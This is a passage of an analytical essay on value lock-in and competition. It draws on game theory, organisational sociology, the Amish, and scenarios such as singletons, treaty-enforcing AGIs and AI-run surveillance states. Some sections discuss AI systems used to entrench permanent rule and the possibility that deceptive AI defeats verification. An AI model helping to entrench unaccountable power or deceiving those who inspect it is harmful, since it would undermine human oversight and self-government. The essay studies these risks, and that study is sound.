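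Whether the founder of the careless lineage has lost anything depends on why it was careless. If its ultimate goal was for its successors to flourish, whatever they valued, it has lost nothing, and it has 23 times as much of what it wanted as the careful actor's lineage could have given it. But if it wanted paperclips and never thought about what its successors would make, it has made a mistake by its own standard. Carlsmith lists this kind of thoughtlessness separately, as a way agents might gain a competitive advantage while acting against their own values.

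Many people would be somewhere between these cases. The essay's guess is that a future run by AI systems resembling an unknown alien species would be about 10% as good as one in which humans stayed in control. Suppose the careless founder similarly values resources that serve changed values at 10% of what they would be worth if they served its own. Even at 90% fidelity, the founder would then value its lineage about 2.4 times as much as it would value the careful actor's holdings if they served the founder's values. Carelessness is the better choice over those 50 generations as long as the founder uses a figure above about 4%. The result reverses if some of the changed values lead to outcomes that the founder hates, such as widespread suffering, because the resources serving those values would then have negative value to the founder.

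Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that human values aren't arbitrary, because they evolved through the same Malthusian struggle that created complex life. It may therefore seem odd to mourn values that lose in competition. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk suggested that people use "values" for two things. An animal's values are largely the strategies by which it survives and spreads, whereas a utilitarian's goals may have nothing to do with her survival. In the first sense, copying a competitor's strategy means taking on its values, so no actor could keep its values fixed while changing its methods.

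Competition gave parents their love for their children, but that doesn't give them a reason to welcome descendants who lack it. Our distant ancestors had no wishes about what we would value, so they lost nothing when we turned out differently. People who do have such wishes can lose something, even if they want their values to change. A woman who hopes her successors will be wiser than she is would be glad to see them abandon her errors after long reflection, but not to see them abandon her kindness because unkind rivals could copy themselves faster.

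## When being hard to change is an advantage

The careful actor in the last section spent time keeping its values fixed, and its rivals took no notice. But rivals who know that an actor can't change may treat it differently, and sometimes better. The economist Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

In one of his examples, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, she won't believe his threat to walk away. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can only take the $16,000 or keep the house.

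The ultimatum game has the same logic. One player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of 100 units. If the responder accepts, they divide the units as proposed, and if not, both get nothing. A proposer who cares only about units will offer 1 to a responder who would accept anything. But if the proposer knows that the responder can't accept less than 40, it will offer 40, because keeping 60 is better than getting nothing. The responder then never has to reject an offer, so it loses nothing by being inflexible.

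Fixed final values don't give an actor this advantage by themselves. An agent with an unchangeable desire for paperclips would still accept 1 unit, because it could get more paperclips with 1 unit than with none. To get 40, it needs either a fixed rule of refusing low offers or a final value that makes refusal attractive, such as a hatred of unfair treatment. An agent could adopt the rule while leaving its final values open to change. The bargaining argument therefore shows that an agent can benefit from fixing something about itself, but that need not be its final values.

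Fixed final values also help in other ways. Rivals have no reason to spend money trying to convert MacAskill's political extremist, and the extremist's allies can rely on him for longer. Suppose two powers are considering a treaty that each would keep only while its values stay the same. If one has a 1% chance per year of changing its values, the treaty would have about a 37% chance of lasting a century. The other might demand better terms to offset this risk, or refuse to sign.

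### When both sides are inflexible

Schelling imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" make an offer binding. Whoever says them first wins, since the other side can only accept or refuse. If they bargain by letter, though, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible positions, and there is no sale.

The same danger limits how common inflexible actors can become. Suppose pairs of actors meet to divide 100 units. Inflexible actors always demand the same amount, more than half. Flexible actors take whatever an inflexible partner leaves them, and split equally with each other. Two inflexible actors get nothing. If actors who earn more become more common, the population settles at the following mix.

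| Inflexible actors demand | Inflexible share of the population | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 18 |

Neither flexible nor inflexible actors drive out the other type. If everyone were flexible, they would earn 50 each. Greedier demands make everyone poorer. They also make inflexible actors more common in the end, because yielding to them leaves so little. But actors who insisted on exactly 50 could deal with each other and with flexible actors without any loss, and in a population of them, someone who demanded 60 would get nothing.

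Another defence is to yield only some of the time. If an actor gives in to a demand for 60 slightly less than five times in six, the demand brings in less than 50 on average, so nobody gains by making it. But rivals have to believe that the actor will accept a total loss about one time in six, which is itself a commitment.

*The Commitment Races problem*, a forum post by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, warns that agents may want to commit as early as possible, sometimes with disastrous results. An agent may commit before it understands its own interests or knows what its rival has already done. Kokotajlo suggests that building AGI and letting it modify itself may create a race to commit. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AI systems, raises a similar worry that credible commitments allow several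 parties to lock in incompatible demands.

These failures are worst when nobody can reverse a commitment. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third party to release the buyer from the bet. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models bargainers who can back down but face a penalty for doing so, and finds that those familiar with each other agree at once. An actor that made itself permanently unable to give way would lose this way of avoiding failure.

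### Preferences that pay because others can see them

In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed a way to study how selection acts on preferences, known as the indirect evolutionary approach. People act on their preferences, but their material earnings determine which preferences spread. Someone who enjoys rejecting insulting offers isn't trying to maximise her earnings, but if proposers can recognise her, they offer her more. She then earns more than people who accept anything, so her preference spreads.

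*What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003; final journal version 2007) showed how general this is. In almost every game, and for almost every kind of departure from simply wanting material gain, some degree of departure raises a player's earnings if other players can see it. A small departure from the choice that maximises earnings barely reduces them directly, because earnings are nearly flat around their maximum. The effect through other players' behaviour is usually larger. Selection therefore won't leave only actors who maximise their own earnings, even though it rewards earnings.

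DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, discuss a game that shows this effect. Two partners each choose how hard to work. With one set of numbers, a partner who puts in effort *a* while the other puts in *b* earns

*a* × (1 + *b*/2 − *a*).

If both actors care only about their own earnings, each chooses an effort of 0.67 and earns 0.444. If one of them instead values the other's earnings a third as much as its own, and both know this, the altruist works harder. This raises the return on its partner's effort, so the partner works harder too. The altruist then earns 0.446 and its selfish partner earns 0.465. Altruism still spreads when altruists are rare, because selfish actors then mostly meet each other and earn 0.444. Two altruists earn 0.469 each.

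Selection can favour spite in the same way. If each partner's effort harms the other, so that *b*/2 is subtracted instead of added, an actor gains by wanting its partner to earn less, because the partner responds by working less. Once everyone is spiteful, they all earn less than selfish actors would. So a visible, fixed preference can help an actor compete even if nobody should want to preserve it.

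In these models, people always respond rationally to each other's preferences. When DiGiovanni and colleagues add actors who choose the same level of effort whoever they meet, altruism is no longer the only stable result. In a single game, a fixed action can even win because it takes less thought. But an actor that plays many different games would need a separate rule for each. If separate rules are enough of a burden, selection again favours actors who have one set of preferences and work out what to do in each game. This is a reason to expect successful agents to combine stable values with flexible methods, though it rests on a model and on numerical experiments with one family of games.

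### Whether others have to see them

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), the economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how the stability of a population depends on whether its members can observe one another's preferences. If nobody can, a stable population must behave as purely self-interested actors could, meaning that nobody could earn more by acting differently alone. Unusual preferences then give no advantage. If everyone can observe preferences, a stable population must be efficient, because newcomers who recognise one another can invade an inefficient one.

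For example, suppose two actors earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. In a population of defectors, newcomers might defect against everyone else but cooperate with each other. They earn 1 against defectors, just as defectors do, but 3 with each other, so they spread. Biologists and economists call this a "secret handshake". DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that it requires a more complicated strategy than always defecting, and the burden of that complexity may stop the newcomers from spreading.

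In practice, agents can usually see only part of each other's preferences. Dekel and colleagues found that a signal fully revealing an opponent's preferences could upset a selfish equilibrium even if players rarely received it. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that an almost uninformative signal doesn't upset equilibria in which each player would do strictly worse by deviating, however often players receive it. Inspecting an agent's preferences reliably a few times may therefore matter more than getting many vague impressions of them.

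Inflexibility can sometimes be an advantage even when nobody can recognise it. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) study a simplified ultimatum game in which proposers offer either an equal split or the smallest possible amount. Suppose everyone in a group of 50 offers 1 unit out of 100, and each member plays both roles with every other member. Someone who rejects such offers gives up 49 units. But she never faces herself, so she meets one fewer rejecter than someone who accepts everything does. One more of her own offers therefore succeeds, which earns her 99 units, and she ends up 50 units ahead of the accepter.

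Players who reject unfair offers keep spreading until they make up about half the group, at which point unfair offers stop being profitable. The advantage disappears in groups of 100 or more, where rejecters lose at least as much as they gain by rejecting everyone's offers. A handful of great powers would be well below this limit, but for the advantage to hold, they would also need to interact repeatedly and grow according to what they earn.

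Actors who gain from seeming inflexible also have a reason to pretend. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) models agents who can mislead others about what they want. Under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable only if an agent would gain less by deviating from it than the effective cost of deception. A power that claimed to have locked its values would therefore need proof that is hard or impossible to fake.

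### Minds that others can inspect

Nobody can check a person's promise by looking inside their head, but an AI system might let others read its code and verify that it couldn't later change some part of itself. Game theorists have studied a simple version of this since 2004, when Moshe Tennenholtz showed that programs able to read one another can cooperate in a single encounter where ordinary players would both defect. A program can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but this rule fails if the same program is written in different words.

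Current language models can understand short programs well enough to avoid this problem some of the time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs written by people and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The most accurate model answered correctly about 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they replaced all the names with meaningless strings. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The programs were short and readable, so the results are weak evidence about checking an AI system whose values are spread across billions of weights.

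Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless in practice to prove how an arbitrary program written by an adversary will behave. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Glass instead gave players written descriptions of each other's strategies. In every encounter, one player, the dictator, could share an endowment or take all of it, and Glass used a language model to determine what the dictator's strategy required.

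In Glass's tournament, a player that shared gave up about a fifth as much as it gained when another player shared with it. It could therefore share with five others and still come out ahead if this persuaded one more to share with it. Of the nine strategies, the most successful shared with anyone who would share in return. Always sharing came second to last, and always taking everything came last. So the winner followed a fixed rule that others could read, but its behaviour changed with its partner. The tournament assumes that players follow their written strategies, which is what real rivals would most need to check.

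If actors could prove that their minds were fixed, inflexible ones would no longer need small groups or rare, reliable signals to have an advantage. This could also hurt actors who stay open, since a rival able to read their code might discover the lowest offer they would accept. Actors can commit to threats as firmly as to promises, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make credible commitments also enables extortion and brinkmanship.

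### Organisations that rarely change

Outside these models, some evidence about inflexibility comes from organisations. In a 1984 paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection tends to favour organisations that are hard to change. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that deliver the same quality each time and can account for what they have done. Organisations become reliable in this way by repeating the same routines every day, and inflexibility is a by-product because well-established routines are hard to alter.

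Hannan and Freeman also argued that reorganising an established business exposes it to some of the risks that new businesses face. Staff have to learn new roles, and old customers may leave before new ones arrive. They expected changes to the core of an organisation, including its stated goals, forms of authority and main technology, to be more dangerous than peripheral changes. They added that inertia is relative, so an organisation that takes a year to adapt may be quick in one market but too slow to survive in another.

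Later tests gave mixed results. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett (1993) studied 1,011 Finnish newspapers over nearly two centuries and found that major changes raised the risk of failure, though the extra risk faded with time. Heather Haveman (1992) studied savings and loan associations in California after new laws and high interest rates had disrupted their old business. Some of those that moved into new markets, especially related ones, did better as a result. Troubled organisations may be more likely to attempt change, which would make change look more dangerous than it is.

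These findings fit the earlier calculation in which a locked lineage did better when disruptions were rare, but they concern routines and products much more than final values. A company could keep its routines for a century while its owners came to want something different from it. An AI lineage might also stay reliable while changing quickly, by testing a new version thoroughly before retiring the old one.

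### Strict churches and the Amish

In the 1994 paper *Why Strict Churches Are Strong*, the economist Laurence Iannaccone argued that churches that demand a lot from their members often have very active congregations because strictness keeps out people who want the benefits of a community but contribute little. Suppose 60 members of a congregation each give it ten hours a week and another 40 give one hour, for an average of 6.4 hours. If the church introduces an embarrassing dress code and 30 of the less active members leave, the average rises to about 8.7. Rules that restrict outside friendships and entertainment also leave the remaining members with more time for the church.

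Iannaccone argued that strictness helps a church only up to a point, because a church that demands too much loses even devoted members. His argument favours staying different from the surrounding society, so a church with the right level of strictness today may have to adjust when that society changes.

Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler (2003) tested a related idea on 83 American communes, most of them founded in the nineteenth century. Religious communes that demanded more sacrifices from their members, such as giving up alcohol or certain possessions, tended to last longer, but they found no such pattern among secular communes. Their sample usefully includes communes that failed, but it can't show whether sacrifice strengthened commitment or already committed groups were more willing to sacrifice.

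The Amish are the best-known strict group that is growing quickly. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College estimated that North America had about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and 411,000 in 2025. At that rate, the population doubles about every 21 years. Few outsiders join, so the growth comes from having large families and keeping most of the children, roughly 85% of whom join the church as adults. If each couple has six children and 85% of them stay, each generation is 2.55 times as large as the one before (3 × 0.85). With two children per couple and the same retention, each generation would be 15% smaller.

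Stricter Amish groups also tend to keep more of their children. In a large Ohio settlement, Charles Hurst and David McConnell (2010) reported that one of the strictest groups kept well over 90%, compared with about 60% in a more permissive one. Some of this difference may come from how hard it is to leave, since strict groups often shun baptised members who go. High retention also doesn't show that members hold the same values as their grandparents did.

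The Amish have also changed their methods. Many have given up farming for carpentry or small businesses, and each community decides which technologies to allow. They are therefore closer to a lineage that keeps some of its values fixed than to one that locks its whole design.

Their success also depends on a tolerant society around them. The Amish are pacifists who rely on others for defence, and they use hospitals staffed by outsiders. In 1972, the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The Amish did not last in Europe, where they originated, and their last congregation there merged with the Mennonites in 1937. If the American Amish kept growing at their present rate, they would outnumber today's US population in about 200 years. Long before then, they would have to provide many services, such as defence and medical care, for themselves,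 and they might have to change to do so. Their growth shows that a strict group can outgrow its neighbours in peacetime, but it doesn't show that such a group could survive rivals willing to attack it.

### Decay, openness and survivors

Hanson's examples of long-lived things that change include firms, nations and software. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he says that software is immortal, yet it "consistently rots". A company's values may change because new managers want new things, which is evidence that values are hard to keep fixed. But an old program often stops working because it stayed the same while the computers around it changed, which suggests that keeping a whole design fixed would be a disadvantage.

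A reader of Hanson's review thought firms age much like organisms because founders leave, trade secrets are lost and success makes firms complacent. The evidence doesn't clearly support this. Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies and found that a company's risk of disappearing in a given year was about the same whatever its age. Half of them disappeared within about ten and a half years, often through mergers or takeovers. Companies may still deteriorate internally as they age, but on average this doesn't seem to make them more likely to disappear.

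At that rate, only about one company in 740 would last a century, and studying only those survivors could be misleading. A historian who saw that they had kept their founders' principles might conclude that firm principles make companies last, which would be wrong if thousands of companies with equally firm principles had failed early. Arguments from the Amish or the Catholic Church have the same problem, because most strict sects are too short-lived to become famous.

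Comparisons between whole societies are harder still to interpret. The earlier claim that today's strongest societies aren't the most controlling fits the United States and the collapse of the Soviet Union, but China has the world's second-largest economy and censors heavily. Openness may also be a result of strength rather than its cause, since wealth may make a government feel secure enough to allow dissent.

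Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns had both the strength and the weakness of a rigid society. The shoguns banned Christianity, restricted foreign contact and kept most of the country at peace for over two centuries. In 1853, American warships arrived with weapons that Japan couldn't match, and by 1868 the shogunate had fallen. The regime lasted while it could keep serious rivals away. But this is only one case, and the shoguns, like most censors, shut out useful knowledge along with foreign beliefs.

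No past ruler could fix people's values directly. Rulers controlled what people said, read and did, but their subjects could conform in public while privately wanting something else. The Amish have to keep their distance from the outside world partly because their children might otherwise prefer it. People designed to want an Amish life could study anywhere and still come home, so their community could avoid some of the sacrifices that strict groups now make to keep members loyal.

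## What could stop competition between actors

The Tokugawa shoguns could keep Japan from changing as long as no serious rival could reach it. An actor with fixed values might stay safe for far longer if one power ruled everywhere, if rivals bound themselves to leave one another alone, or if defenders could always keep what they held. Technological maturity would also help, because no new invention could upset a settled order.

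### Why a local ruler can't steer evolution

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines people who run copies of their minds on computers and hire specialised programs to do more and more of their thinking. Someone who still does her own arithmetic may enjoy it, but she earns less than competitors who buy everything from the most efficient supplier. Bostrom fears that competition could eventually eliminate play, friendship and perhaps consciousness itself, even though hardly anyone would have chosen this.

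A government could tax the specialised programs and subsidise people who live fuller lives. Suppose this lowers its country's growth from 4% to 3% a year, while a neighbour of the same size has no such tax. After 200 years, the neighbour's economy is about seven times as large. The government has controlled selection among its own citizens, but selection now acts between countries. If the government foresees this, it may drop the tax at once, so competition can change its behaviour before either country has fallen behind.

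Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside rivals to outcompete it if it grows slowly. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a moral code that people everywhere enforce. It wouldn't have to ban experiments, as long as it could step in if one turned out badly.

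A singleton may not be the only thing that could stop competition. In Shulman's race through space, the patient colonists postpone their happy lives until the race is over, so they need no singleton if they can keep what they have claimed. Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders.

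### A single dominant power

The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take China or the United States from about 15% to 95%. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far ahead, because faster growth makes a small lead matter more. A country one year ahead of its rival produces twice as much if output doubles every year, and a hundred times as much if output grows a hundredfold every year.

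In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that any power will take over. He thinks the only scenario that comes close to explaining how one could is a single AI system improving itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind, and he has long been sceptical of that. Immortality wouldn't be enough to end competition, since it is easy to imagine immortals competing. Until recently, biologists thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria certainly compete.

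Several countries might also speed up at about the same time, and even a huge lead in wealth might not allow conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it can aim at Seoul give it much more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. On the other hand, a world government could form without conquest, perhaps through an ideology that doesn't exist yet. Assadi points out that someone in 600 guessing which state would unite the Middle East and North Africa would probably have considered Persia and Byzantium and missed the rise of Islam. No state has ruled the whole world, but this is weak evidence about the future because the technology to do so is recent.

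If a dominant power did arise, Finnveden and colleagues think it could probably stay dominant. Many past regimes fell when their own soldiers turned against them or stood aside. A regime whose army and police were AGI systems that shared its goals wouldn't face this danger, and rebels outside the government would be hopelessly outmatched. MacAskill describes a ruler who gives an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution, makes every military and police robot obey it, and has it stop anyone from building disloyal ones.

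The ruler could even assign an AI system to watch each person full-time. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that, at 2022 prices, enough computing power to match a human brain costs about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people would then cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the cost would be about $7 trillion a year after 20 years, and economic growth could make that easy to afford.

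They expect that much less surveillance would be enough. The ruler mainly has to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, amassing comparable power, or settling parts of space outside its control. They are most uncertain about computer security, because a single hack might do more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one.

### Rivals inside the government

A ruler without outside rivals can still have competition among its departments. If it gives the largest budgets to the departments that report the best results, it may over time end up with departments that are good at producing reports, much as the token market produced agents that were brief and wrong. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to regulate its internal affairs closely enough that nothing within it could overturn its constitution.

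Finnveden and colleagues reply that selection would have little to act on, because the ruler could use identical software throughout, along with the resets and supervision described earlier. This is convincing for routine work, but less so if the ruler wants its AI systems to become more capable, since an overseer may not understand what a much more capable system is doing. The ruler might therefore have to ban the best AI available, which it could safely do only if it really had no rivals.

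Some rulers would also face a conflict among their own aims. A ruler might want to keep power, obey its citizens and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the citizens to want a different government, the ruler would have to give up one of these aims, even if every AI system had stayed loyal.

Without competition, a world government might also get worse at its job, which Hanson calls "rot". Assadi mentions this possibility but also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its leaders could follow a rule of avoiding all change, which is easier to apply than a rule of avoiding only dangerous change. Incompetence has often brought down governments that had capable enemies, but it would be less dangerous to a government without them, unless that government became too incompetent to keep itself running.

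### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

A ruler could achieve all this gradually. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, a government uses 10 secure years to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40. Surviving each term is very likely but not certain, so the risk of losing power could still be considerable over many terms. The table compares terms that double in length with terms that always last 10 years, assuming a 95% chance of surviving each term.

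| Time in power | Chance if terms double | Chance if every term lasts 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 310 years | 77% | 20% |
| 10,230 years | 60% | less than 1 in 10²² |
| about 10.5 million years | 36% | effectively zero |

Nearly all the difference comes from the doubling of term lengths, so critics would do best to challenge the assumption that each term lets the government secure another twice as long. If the risk also halved with each term, starting from 5%, the government would have about a 90% chance of lasting forever.

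This could get easier with practice. Finnveden and colleagues note that a ruler who proceeds in stages can spread out the cost, learn to build more stable AI systems, and decide gradually which values to fix. A group unsure of its values might start by preventing war and settle the rest over centuries.

Meanwhile, suppose a rival starts at 1% of the government's size and grows 3% a year faster. It reaches about 1.3% by the end of the first term, 2.4% by the end of the second and 8% by the end of the third. It matches the government's size in about year 156, early in the fifth term. By then, the government has had several chances to stop it while it was still small. But if the rival doubles in relative size every year, it overtakes the government in under seven years, before the first term ends.

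MacAskill and his critics therefore disagree about whether an actor can entrench itself before a faster-growing rival displaces it.

AI could speed up both the push for stability and the changes that threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues quote Hanson's suggestion that a society of emulated human minds might experience a thousand years for every calendar year. They think human rulers in such a world would want far more stability just to stay safe during their own lifetimes, which gives them a motive to start securing it. But the same speed makes the first step harder, since ten years in power could mean surviving ten thousand years' worth of politics and invention.

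### Agreements that bind

Assadi uses the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, to show that rivals can solve problems such as overfishing without a government above them. In the 1970s, when overfishing was a risk, the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the waters into numbered places. They drew lots for the places, moved along one place each day, and policed the system themselves.

Great powers have more trouble trusting one another. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving that country 60% of the disputed resources, but this would make it stronger, and it might then demand the rest. To make their promises credible, countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke their word. They might also jointly build what Assadi calls "treaty bots", machines that enforce an agreement whatever either side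 later wants.

MacAskill describes two countries that agree to make all their military and police AI systems obey a treaty, with each checking that the other has complied. Such a treaty could last indefinitely. Finnveden and colleagues similarly suggest that rivals could design an AGI whose goal is the compromise itself and give that AGI the weapons to enforce it.

The outcome then depends on whether each side can trust what the other has helped to build. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked honest to expert readers but secretly cheated. The winning program changed how much of the measurement data it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. That cheat was hidden in readable code written by a person, whereas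 Assadi warns that future AI systems may understand their own workings no better than people understand their brains. He sees no strong reason to expect transparency to beat deception.

A perfectly binding treaty would end the competition, but it might not protect the weaker party's values, because its terms could still reflect who would have won. In the earlier example, the holders of values A start in the majority, but the faster-growing holders of B eventually outnumber them. If both groups foresee this, the holders of B have little reason to sign away most of what they expect to win, though they might accept slightly less in return for certainty or an earlier share. The holders of A would do better if they could threaten to stop B while A was still in the majority.

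A treaty also has to cover newcomers. If ten powers agree to limit their growth and an eleventh doesn't, the eleventh can outgrow them all. An alliance strong enough to prevent this would be close to Bostrom's singleton.

### Territory that nobody can take

The people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean could go on hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi treats this isolation as a strong defensive advantage. It protected a way of life that would not have survived competition with farmers on the mainland.

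MacAskill thinks star systems may be similarly easy to defend. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a better way to attack, but at technological maturity there would be no more such inventions. If defence still had the advantage at that point, every group could keep its territory for as long as it liked. Groups might still trade or give away star systems, but the way the systems were first divided would have a lasting influence on who held them.

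This would move the competition earlier rather than prevent it. The strongest groups at the start of settlement would get most star systems if whoever arrived first kept them, and the richest groups would if governments auctioned them. Settlement could start soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. A lineage that locked its values before settlement began would need to stay competitive only until the spacecraft had claimed their targets, though it would also have to be as patient as Shulman's colonists.

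Nobody knows whether defence would have the advantage in the end. Even if it did, a society still open to persuasion could hold all its territory and adopt a neighbour's values, while one that had used self-modification to fix its values could not. Defensive advantage and self-modification together therefore make values more stable than either does alone.

### Settlers and aliens

Distance protects settlers from their founders as well as from their enemies, so a group that leaves for a star outside a ruler's control can build a rival civilisation there. Finnveden and colleagues say a dominant institution would have to prevent such departures until its own spacecraft had claimed everything within reach, leaving other groups nowhere to settle.

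The ruler's own settlers might also change. Bostrom's solution is to give every settler a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws, including one to pass this desire on. The checks on each new generation would get stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of defection approached zero. But that chance would have to fall quickly enough. Suppose a line of settlers has a 10% chance of defecting in the first generation. If the chance halves every generation, the line has about an 81% chance of staying loyal for ever. If the chance is instead 10% divided by the generation number, it also approaches zero, but the line has only about a 24% chance of still being loyal after a million generations, and this keeps falling towards zero.

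As Bostrom suggests, a singleton could wait to settle distant space until its checks were good enough, since no rival would take it first. Two loyal settlements might still develop different habits over millions of years. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving both the same stored procedure for resolving any differences when they meet.

Ruling Earth would not prevent competition with aliens. Hanson expects that even a power that dominated our civilisation would have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its values wouldn't last for ever. Finnveden and colleagues consider aliens the main exception to their argument, because they might be stronger than us when we meet them. But they estimate that first contact is billions of years away, even if aliens are fairly common. The outcome would depend on whether either side could take territory that the other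 had already settled. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will make it impossible to travel beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies, and whoever controls such a group of galaxies by then will never meet outsiders again.

This objection does more to limit how long a lock-in could last than to support the LessWrong critic's argument. Values that survived for a billion years would have lasted about 200,000 times as long as writing has. But a ruler who took the aliens seriously would have a reason to keep improving its methods, and couldn't safely stagnate as Caplan describes.

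### When there is nothing left to invent

New technologies have often changed what people value. Farming let larger groups live close together, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues point out that such changes would end at technological maturity. Invention would probably slow before then, as the remaining discoveries became harder to find. In the earlier calculation, rarer disruptions favoured actors who had locked their whole design.

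However, maturity wouldn't stop some actors from growing faster than others. Assadi argues that it might even make selection more effective. Recent technology has changed so quickly that the practices best suited to one period had no time to take over before the next began. He compares this to the saying that generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only if the next war is different.

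Suppose ten sets of values start with equal shares of the population, and one grows 1% faster per period than the others. It has 23% of the population after 100 periods and, if nothing changes, 99% after about 680. But if an invention gives a different set the advantage after 100 periods, the first set never takes over.

This is Hanson's second route to stable values, in which competition selects the fittest values. Similarly, in Harris's result about programs with a fitness ceiling, competition ends with locked programs in control. The LessWrong critic's mechanism could therefore also lock in values, though these would be the most competitive values rather than chosen ones.

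Wealth might not protect other values for long. Digital minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and Bostrom notes that even a civilisation expanding at the speed of light couldn't gain territory as fast as an unchecked population could grow. Average income would then fall towards the minimum needed to survive, so few people could afford to live in ways that slowed their growth.

Values might also stabilise without a takeover or a victory for the fittest values. Finnveden and colleagues think this could happen by default if technology were mature, people no longer aged, and anyone could cheaply build AI systems that reliably pursued any goal equally well. Under the last condition, called decoupling, no set of values would grow faster than another, so the mix that existed at maturity could persist. If decoupling failed, the fittest values would gradually replace the rest. Change would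 eventually stop in either case, but people alive today would have much more influence over the result with decoupling.

### The danger of restraining competition

People who fear the values that competition favors may want an authority that can restrain it. In *What We Owe the Future*, which Hanson reviewed, MacAskill suggested that humanity might spend centuries in a "long reflection", safe from disaster and free to debate what a good society would be. He also considered international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops one company from dominating a market.

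Hanson replies that any body powerful enough to do this could also freeze values. He guesses that central organisations, or a global mob, would make values converge much faster than competition would. He suspects that many people who favour such regulation believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. He says MacAskill doesn't consider the risk of freezing values, which is a little unfair because MacAskill wrote of a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. Those institutions could still freeze values, however.

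One response is to fix only the rules for making changes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that could resist all change except from approved sources, such as votes or moral reflection. It would need many of the same tools as a dictatorship, including loyal AGI systems and control over weapons. Its founders would have to be willing to accept results they disliked. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime more likely to become global and permanent.

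### How likely these stops are

Assadi doesn't estimate the chance of an evolutionary future, but he shows how to calculate a minimum from one's other beliefs. If such a future is inevitable when all three of his conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these).

Someone who gives each of these conditions a 50% chance has to accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future, assuming that humanity doesn't first go extinct or lose control to AI. To get that minimum below 1%, they must be nearly certain of one condition, or give each about a 79% chance of holding if the ones before it fail. Assadi thinks the evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, and that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake.

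The last two probabilities may be higher than they first appear, because the conditions can fail for the same reason. For example, if deception is easier than verification, treaties would be unreliable and a power could hide preparations for an attack that its neighbours thought impossible. The true chance could also be well above the minimum, because a world government might choose not to restrain competition, or might last a million years and then break up into rival states whose competition would shape most of the future.
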